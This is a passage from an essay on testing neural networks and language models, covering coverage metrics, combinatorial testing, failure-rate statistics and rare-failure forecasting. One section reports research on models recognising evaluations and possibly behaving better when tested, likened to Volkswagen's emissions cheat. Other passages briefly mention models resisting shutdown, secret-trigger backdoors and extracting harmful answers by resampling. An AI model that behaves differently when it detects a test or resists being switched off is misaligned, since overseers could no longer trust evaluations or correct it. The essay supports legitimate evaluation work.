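Statement coverage would have exposed this fault in the three-line conventional program that computes the same function. The program's last line runs only for inputs above 1, so full coverage requires a test with such an input, and every such test fails. Neuron coverage does not require such a test, because it counts a neuron as covered once it has been on in any test, even if no test has it off.

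Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for their measure with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. But an ordinary face would activate the nose neuron and a red car would activate the colour neuron, so neuron coverage would count both as covered even though no test had shown a red nose.

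Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure given without its threshold is almost meaningless. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs covered every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues ran 10,000 digits through a network of the same design and covered only 57.7 per cent of its neurons at their stricter threshold.

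### Finer measures

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts later measures by whether they concern single neurons, combinations of neurons within a layer or combinations across layers, and puts measures of distance from the training data in a separate class. In the table, a neuron's "usual range" means the range of its outputs on the training data.

| Unit | Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
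|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's usual range that the tests have reached | Values outside that range, and combinations |
| Single neuron | Boundary coverage | Neurons pushed above or below their usual range | Everything inside the usual range |
| One layer | Combination coverage | On-off patterns of small groups of neurons | Larger groups |
| One layer | Neural coverage (NLC) | How widely the neurons' outputs spread, and how they vary together | A point at which testing is complete |
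| Across layers | Sign-sign coverage | Pairs in which one neuron seems to switch another on or off | The size of the outputs |
| Across layers | Causal coverage | Connections whose effects the tests bring out | Connections in the layers nobody selected |
| Training data | Surprise coverage | Bands of distance from the training data that the tests have reached | Differences between inputs at the same distance |

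Suppose the toy network's training inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so each neuron's usual range is also 0 to 1. For multisection coverage, a tester divides each range into ten sections. The ten inputs 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 reach all 20 sections. Every output is 1, and the tests do not reveal the fault at 2.

*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced boundary coverage, which does better in this case. The tester needs an input above 1 to push the first neuron above 1, and an input below 0 to push the second above 1. Every such input gives a wrong answer. Combination coverage also works, because only three on-off patterns are possible here, and two of them require inputs outside the range from 0 to 1.

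The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable in larger networks. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, each with four on-off patterns, so there are about two million patterns to cover. Groups of three have 1.3 billion patterns, and a whole network has far too many to list. *NPC* (2022) describes the dilemma that a few inputs can nearly reach full coverage on a coarse measure, while a very fine measure needs a huge number of inputs.

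Translating MC/DC to networks creates a different problem. In the alarm program, a tester can change "low" while keeping "sinking" fixed, but someone testing a network can change only its input, which usually changes the output of nearly every neuron. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, proposes four measures inspired by MC/DC. One of them, sign-sign coverage, requires only that one neuron in a layer and one in the next layer switch on or off, while the other neurons in the first layer stay on or off as before. The outputs of those other neurons may still have changed in size, so they may be what switched the neuron in the next layer.

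Neural coverage, published in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how much neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the coverage score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the four tests exercise everything the first two did.

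The measure's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for real networks, the lowest score was up to 10.4 per cent below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

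### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Early studies seemed to show that coverage could detect faults, because adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues instead that the tests found failures because the programs that generated them were searching for adversarial examples, and that the high coverage probably contributed little.

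Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this directly by modifying two standard programs that search for adversarial examples so that they also optimized for spreading activity across more neurons. They made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the rate of successful attacks, only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

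Some of the negative correlations may come from the experiment's design. A program that has to spread activity as well as cause errors will probably cause fewer errors, and the average success rate did fall from 65 to 35 per cent as the weight on spreading activity increased. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests than against measuring it afterwards.

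The evidence for natural inputs doesn't depend on that design. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between a natural test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong. A correlation appeared only when the test set included adversarial inputs.

### The same measures on language models

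Nearly all of this work concerned image networks. Ren and colleagues applied seven measures to language models: neuron coverage, multisection coverage, two versions of boundary coverage, two versions of neural coverage, and causal coverage. They varied the thresholds and numbers of sections, which gave 11 settings. The main results cover 33 configurations, with each setting applied to three models: BERT (110 million weights), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (seven billion).

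The models performed four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. T5 and Llama-2 also translated and summarised text. The study averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which saves computation but can hide brief activity. A neuron that outputs 1 for one token out of 128 and 0 for the rest averages less than 0.01.

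To see whether coverage responds to errors, researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. They made slightly altered copies that the model still classified correctly, and other altered copies that it got wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, and both kinds of copy raised it by nearly the same amount. For BERT-type models, one version of boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with the harmless copies and by 19.8 with the ones that caused errors. Across all configurations, the extra coverage from errors was only 0.32 per cent according to the paper's summary, or 0.28 per cent by its average per case. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester recognise a set that contains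 failures.

The measures worked better for identifying varied test sets. The researchers compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by altering a small selection of them many times. They expected the original set to score highest, followed by a large set of altered copies and then a smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of the 33 configurations, and also in 18 of 22 cases for translation and summarising. Most of the exceptions involved neural coverage, or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that every set scored close to 100 per cent.

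Kim and colleagues had already criticised this kind of comparison because it assumes in advance which set is more diverse. On images, they found that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen pictures produced nearly the same overall spread of neuron activity as the full test set. The figure of 26 out of 33 therefore shows how often coverage agreed with the researchers' idea of variety, which is reasonable, though others are possible.

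To test a second kind of variety, Ren and colleagues measured coverage on 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of the 33 configurations. A tester who has labels can count the categories directly, so this result is mainly useful for choosing among unlabelled texts.

Coverage also helped in the search for new failures. A program took 1,000 texts and altered them at random, for example by swapping in a synonym or changing a tense, until it had made 10,000 new ones. In the guided runs, it kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again. The table shows how many of the new texts caused a wrong classification:

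| Guidance | Failures among 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage, both ends | 1,815 |
| Boundary coverage, upper end only | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The three measures together raised the failure rate from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a difference of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35 per cent, but its detailed results support the larger figure.) The paper calls this a slight improvement, though it means 29 per cent more failures. The effect of a weak signal can accumulate in a search like this, because the program keeps building on the texts that raised coverage.

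Measuring the three kinds of coverage took about 265 seconds. At the unguided rate, a tester could find 2,045 failures by making about 12,900 random texts instead of 10,000. The paper doesn't report how long the unguided search took, so we can't tell which approach is faster. On translation and summarising, the guided search also degraded the models' output more, but measuring coverage took over two hours.

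### Covering the conditions of use

All these measures require the network's internal values, which a customer who uses a model over the internet can't see. Testers can instead measure how well their tests cover the conditions in which the system will be used. For a car's vision system, they might list the weather, the light, the type of road and what is ahead of the car. With three options for each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

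*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of options appears together in some test. Nine tests are enough:

| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | motorway | car |
| 2 | clear | dusk | town | cyclist |
| 3 | clear | night | country | pedestrian |
| 4 | rain | day | town | pedestrian |
| 5 | rain | dusk | country | car |
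| 6 | rain | night | motorway | cyclist |
| 7 | snow | day | country | cyclist |
| 8 | snow | dusk | motorway | pedestrian |
| 9 | snow | night | town | car |

There are 54 possible pairs, and each test covers six of them, so the nine tests cover every pair exactly once. They cover only 36 of the 108 combinations of three options. If the system misses pedestrians in the rain at dusk but handles any two of these conditions together, the nine tests will not reveal the failure.

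*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of software in which combinations of six or fewer factors were enough to trigger most failures. This finding is a good reason to test small combinations first, but it may not hold for neural networks. An adversarial photograph can cause an error through tiny changes to thousands of pixels, which a list of road conditions would not include.

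For the same reason, one photograph per row is far too few. Code coverage works best if the inputs that exercise the same item all pass or all fail. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* points out that adversarial inputs break this assumption for networks. Two nearly identical pictures of a cyclist in town at dusk belong to the same row, yet the network may recognise the cyclist in only one of them.

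The table also gives a pedestrian on a snowy motorway the same weight as a car on a clear day. By weighting the rows by how often they occur, testers could estimate a failure rate, which they cannot do from coverage alone. The table also includes only the conditions somebody thought of. At Five, cameras produced lens flares that looked like traffic lights. The engineers there could have covered every combination of weather and road without including a low sun at an angle that causes such flares.

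Some researchers have a second network find the factors. Kim and colleagues use one to reduce each input to a short list of learned features, then count the combinations of features that the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. But the learned features depend on the examples used to train the second network, so a condition missing from those examples may be missing from the features too.

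A list of conditions has an advantage over counting neurons because it stays the same when developers retrain the network, so testers who rerun the test set know that it covers the same conditions as before. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) recommends using both measures because together they provide more assurance.

### Conditions for testing a language model

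The conditions are harder to list for a system that answers questions in ordinary language. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) proposes factors for testing military systems in which a language model answers from a collection of documents. They include the user's expertise and deadline, typing errors and false assumptions in the question, and scanned pages or tables in the documents. They also include whether the collection contains the answer and how many documents the system has to combine.

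O'Brien recommends tests that may be hard for a model trained to please people. In these, the right answer is "no", the user has stated something false, or the documents don't contain the answer and the system should report that. O'Brien also recommends testing the same fact in both directions, since a model that can get from A to B may fail to get from B to A.

O'Brien acknowledges that even a short list of factors produces more combinations than anyone can test. The tables list eight suggested factors for the question and 18 for the documents. With only two options each, these would give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations, but eight well-chosen tests could include every pair of options. A supplier could therefore report 100 per cent coverage of pairs after asking the system eight questions, so a buyer should ask what the percentage measures and how many tests were run.

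### Using coverage to vary the tests

Pei and colleagues argue that neuron coverage doesn't need to predict failures to be useful, because it can help testers avoid repeating the same kind of test. Their program uses three similar networks as pseudo-oracles for one another, and changes an image until one of them disagrees with the other two. It can also try to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated.

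In three trials on handwritten digits, adding the second goal raised neuron coverage by only about one percentage point. The program found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements, but the altered images differed from the originals by 7 to 30 per cent more. Pei and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because a hundred slight variations of one failure may all have the same cause. However, they measured how much each image differed from its original, which doesn't show that the failures had different causes.

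*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) provides better support for using coverage. Programs guided by coverage found fewer failures than programs that searched for errors directly. But retraining a network on the failures from the direct search did not repair the failures found with coverage, so the two methods found different weaknesses. Yan et al. (2020) likewise found that measures based on a network's structure and measures based on its training data complement each other.

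Varied test inputs are most valuable when checking the answers is expensive. Suppose a car maker has a million unlabelled video frames and can pay people to label 10,000. A random selection might consist mostly of clear motorways. Choosing frames that activate new neurons, or that lie far from the training data, would probably include more unusual scenes. The car maker doesn't need to decide what percentage of coverage is high enough, because it only has to know which frames are least like the ones it has already chosen. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar use for text.

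## Estimating failure rates from a sample of inputs

Coverage doesn't measure how often a system will fail in use. To estimate that, testers need a sample in which each kind of input appears as often as it does in use, and statistical methods to generalize from the sample to untested inputs. This approach looks promising for a frozen network, because the required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the input space and the network is easy to copy.

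### Where chance enters a deterministic system

A deterministic system can have a failure probability even though it either always fails on a given input or never does. Butler and Finelli explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs come from the outside world, and nobody knows when one that triggers a fault will arrive. Its failures therefore occur at unpredictable times.

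A system's *operating profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use. The probability of failure per input is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that cause a failure.

If customers need the toy network to output 1 for every input from 0 to 2, it fails on every input above 1 and up to 2. For a customer whose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the failure probability is 0.5. For a customer with only one input in 1,000 above 1, it is 0.001, even though the weights and the fault are the same. The Pentium's failure rate also depended on its users, which is why Intel's and IBM's estimates were so far apart.

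If a deterministic network passes a test on the input 0.5, repeating the test a million times adds no information. Only new draws from the operating profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use, add evidence about the failure rate. Even different inputs add little if they are too similar. Ten thousand video frames from one sunny drive differ in their pixels, but a tester learns little from them about how the network performs in rain.

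If a chatbot picks its words at random, running one prompt with ten thousand different seeds gives a good estimate of the failure rate for that prompt. To estimate the failure rate for the whole product, testers have to sample prompts as well as seeds.

### The rule of three

The best result a tester can hope for is a long series of tests without a failure. If the probability of failure is p, one fresh test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs n to be large enough that a system this bad would get through all the tests at most 5 per cent of the time:

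(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The 60 bolts in the earlier example follow the same rule, since 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, also give a multiple of 3 for 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 for 99 per cent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Needed without a failure, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
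|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 inputs | 3,000 tests | 4,600 tests |
| 1 in a million inputs | 3 million tests | 4.6 million tests |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) |

The formula does not depend on the size of the input space. Testing every possible photograph is impossible, but 3,000 drawn at random from the operating profile can be enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. The tester does not need to specify what a cyclist looks like in pixels or limit how steeply the network's output changes. Random sampling can therefore be used more widely than exhaustive testing or proof, but its conclusion is weaker because some inputs may still fail.

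If one test fails and the developers don't change the network, they need about 4.7/p tests in total to support the same claim. If they retrain the network to correct the fault, they must start counting again from zero.

### Why 340,000 years was too long

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for an airliner's systems, although regulators excluded software faults from it. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

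Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They added that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten units.

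Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers correct faults, which they usually do as they find them, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The second is to have separate teams write several versions and combine their outputs by voting. But engineers would have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

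Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what a person who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 observed hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of running another billion hours, it must already have been observed for a billion hours without a failure.

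An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a system needs grounds for it, such as the company's record of meeting its targets in all of its last ten projects. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, n successes in n projects make the chance of success next time (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 here. That leaves an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh project falls short, far too high for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered proofs, but objected that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They concluded that even if engineers built something this reliable, they would not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

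Daniels and Tudor (2022) are more optimistic in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They report that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to meet its requirements. (The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did meet its requirements, but those requirements were dangerous.) This impressive record came from careful development as well as testing. But developers could trace each line of that software to a requirement, so the record offers little support for neural networks.

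Testing is much more useful for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants under which no one may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Thirty thousand representative tests without a failure would support that figure, and designers can add a separate safety system to reduce the remaining risk.

### A million copies in four months

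Developers of a frozen network can shorten these test times by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli's table stopped at 10,000 units because physical units are expensive, but copying a network costs almost nothing. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in 3,000 hours, or about four months.

The testing may take less than four months. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second would process about 10¹⁴ sets of readings in 3 billion hours. At a billion tests a second, the speed assumed earlier for the toy network, a computer would get through them in 30 hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that faster-than-normal testing could work in principle for slow systems, but they expected real-time systems to use all the power of their computers. Developers can now run a small controller's network on a far more powerful machine than the one it will ship on.

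The copies must receive different inputs, since a million copies fed the same recorded flight amount to one test.

Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each isn't the same as running one copy for a million hours. Their example is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535. Any number of copies could run 60,000 times each without failing. The objection applies to agents, whose memory and files build up as they work, and to the software around a network, but not to a network that keeps nothing from one set of readings to the next. Daniels and Tudor accept that the usual statistics may suit a simple safety switch with no memory. Short tests of an agent could miss a failure that appears only on the third day of a job, and OpenAI says that evaluations of long-running agents should reflect the length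 of real tasks as well as their variety.

### The simulator and the judge

To use a million copies, developers also need 3 billion hours of suitable inputs. Nobody has recorded that much flying of one kind, so most of the inputs would have to come from a simulator. The statistical result then applies to the simulator's mix of inputs, and it applies to real flights only if their mix matches the simulator's.

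Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mixes must be identical, not just similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The records of normal operation don't contain this combination. A new customer whose inputs match the records except for occasionally including this combination would see failures that the records gave no reason to expect.

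Suppose that 1 per cent of the hours in use involve conditions that the simulator leaves out. The network may fail in all of those hours, so its true failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent however many simulated hours it has survived. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the developers would have to know that the omitted conditions occur in less than about a billionth of real flying hours. They can't learn this from experience unless somebody observes real flying for billions of hours. Running the million copies therefore makes the simulated testing much faster, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to find out which conditions occur in real flying.

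People can also be wrong about which inputs matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A simulator based on the developer's claim would have left those signals out.

Testers also need an automatic test oracle, because 10¹⁴ outputs are too many for people to check. The 3/p rule assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them at random, testers need twice as many tests. If it always misses one kind, such as a plausible altitude that is slightly too low, more tests won't reveal those failures. False alarms could also far outnumber the few real failures, since an oracle that wrongly rejects one output in 1,000 would reject 3 million in 3 billion tests.

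Estimating a failure rate from a sample works best when an exact oracle can determine whether each output is correct, and when the inputs are few and well understood. Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser comes close to meeting these conditions, because the conventional algorithm it replaced can check its answers. For a system that recognises pedestrians or advises people about their lives, judging the outputs and understanding the range of inputs are harder problems than finding the computing time to run the tests.

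### When the environment changes

The Ariane 5 disaster of 1996 shows that a program with a good record can fail under a new operating profile. Software reused from Ariane 4 converted a figure related to sideways speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767, and on Ariane 5 the figure grew too large.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster after take-off than Ariane 4, and a value calculated from that speed soon exceeded the software's limit. The calculation was no longer needed, since it served to align the instruments before launch. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure. One test on Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the fault that any number of further tests on Ariane 4's would have missed.

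The environment can change without anyone intending it. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. By the 3/p rule, its owner could then have claimed with 95 per cent confidence that it failed less than once in about 11,700 hours, but it would have failed the next day. The rule requires every hour to be an independent draw from the same profile, and none of those hours came from a leap day.

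People who talk to chatbots also change what they ask about over time. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often new models would misbehave. Their predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when based on recent ChatGPT conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The older inputs gave less accurate but still useful predictions. This result applies to fairly ordinary misbehaviour in chats, and new abilities or tools could change what people ask for much more abruptly.

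### When people look for failures

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from the operating profile. If only one input in a billion makes a network fail, a user who sends random inputs will rarely encounter one. But an attacker who has found one, such as an adversarial photograph, can send it every time, and the failure rate is then 100 per cent.

Identical copies help attackers as well as testers, because someone who obtains one copy can search it privately for a harmful input and then use that input against all the others. No failure rate measures this danger, which depends on how hard people search and how much they know. Testers can report how much effort a skilled team put into searching without finding a harmful input, but that is a different kind of evidence from passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests.

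An attacker may be able to get a harmful answer from a chatbot that samples its answers just by repeating the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five language models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

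These models are small, and another model judged their answers, so a few of the rare "harmful" ones may be misclassified. Whatever the exact figures, a low failure rate per answer protects a user who asks once much better than it protects the public from someone who asks 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request without intent to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

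### When the system recognises a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

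The cars behaved consistently, so a laboratory could have repeated its tests on thousands of them and got the same excellent result. More such tests would only have made people more confident in a false conclusion. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because the two often look different and its training included many examples of both. The weights stay frozen and the outputs may be repeatable, but the tests and the real requests fall in different parts of the input space.

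Researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them a record of a conversation or task and asking whether it came from a test. The usual score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. In the first systematic measurement, in 2025, the best of nine models scored 0.83. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records and reported scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family, so models released since then may well do better.

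The details need some caution because Li and colleagues found that the ratings depended partly on which model had written the text, which can change the models' ranking. They also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports a difference between tests and real use in the internal activity of all six models it studied, large enough for a simple classifier to score above 0.7.

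At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own work came from tests. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the items in each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Many evaluations have an obvious format, such as an exam question. Some of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

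A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests of whether they behave as intended. A model may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

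If a model can distinguish tests from real use, testing can greatly underestimate its failure rate. For example, a model might recognise 99 per cent of tests and behave perfectly in them, but give a harmful answer to one in 100 of the requests it classifies as real. In 3,000 tests, it would classify only about 30 as real, and the chance that it passes all 30 is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. A tester who saw no failures would then claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, when in real use it would be nearly ten times that.

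### Real conversations as test inputs

Testers can avoid many of these problems by taking their inputs from real use. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the predicted rate after release. Once the model was released, OpenAI applied the same graders to real traffic to check the predictions.

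The model classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real traffic. Most predicted misbehaviour rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older evaluations also covered, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time when a rate changed by at least half between models. The older evaluations, which used prompts chosen for their difficulty, were correct 54 per cent of the time.

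For the release of GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot. OpenAI predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

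Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' replies, with access to the original records and a matching copy of the code. When a model was then shown a real and an imitated continuation and asked which was real, it was wrong 49.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Outside auditors and others without OpenAI's records would find this much harder.

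Williams and colleagues note that a replay of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of including one is about 10 per cent, and by the 3/p rule a tester would need 30 million conversations to rule out a failure rate that high.

### Predicting failures from near misses

Recording only passes and failures discards useful information. A model may answer two requests safely even though it was much more likely to give a dangerous answer to the first than to the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in likelihood to predict failures too rare to appear in its tests.

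They first estimated, for each request in a test set, the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour. When that behaviour was producing a specific sentence, they could calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without generating responses until the sentence appeared. They then extrapolated the trend in the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests.

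The trend is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance for the worst request |
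|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The last two rows are forecasts. Based on them, a developer who had tested only 1,000 requests and seen no failures would still have reason to expect some after release. The shape of the trend comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century.

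Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their combinations of test size and forecast size, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

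The approach also works for a model that involves no random draw. In another experiment, models with different instructions chose between two actions, one of them undesirable, such as resisting being switched off. A model that always takes the likelier action goes wrong when the probability of the undesirable one passes 50 per cent. Even from test sets in which this never happened, testers could forecast how often it would. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Unlike an inspector of bolts, who can't see how near an unbroken bolt came to breaking, testers can read a frozen network's internal values and see how close it came to failing.

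Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer, but they are hardly accurate enough to certify an aircraft. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, and they depend on just ten requests, so chance affects them. Jones and colleagues assumed that the requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the tests, and that nobody adapts their requests to the model's replies. The method also relies on near misses in the tests to predict failures. A backdoor that only a secret signature opens would leave no trace in the ten worst requests.

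Angell and colleagues later estimated the rates of rare failures by making harmful answers more common in the sample and then correcting for this in the calculation. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a one-in-10,000 probability of a harmful answer to a given request.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied models that always choose the most likely token, so the only randomness is in the input. They estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though only for single tokens and for models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for texts causing the rare output often found none and gave an estimate of zero, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety. Of the two methods that did best, one was less biased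 and the other tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the one that overestimates.

Developers who want to prevent a rare failure also need realistic examples of it to see what goes wrong. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods meant to produce such examples without extensive sampling. They collected a billion answers from a small language model, which gave them genuine examples of behaviours with probabilities as low as one in 100,000. Methods that took little computation, such as instructing the model to show the behaviour, produced examples unlike the genuine ones. The methods that came closest still had to sample the model many times first to find real cases.
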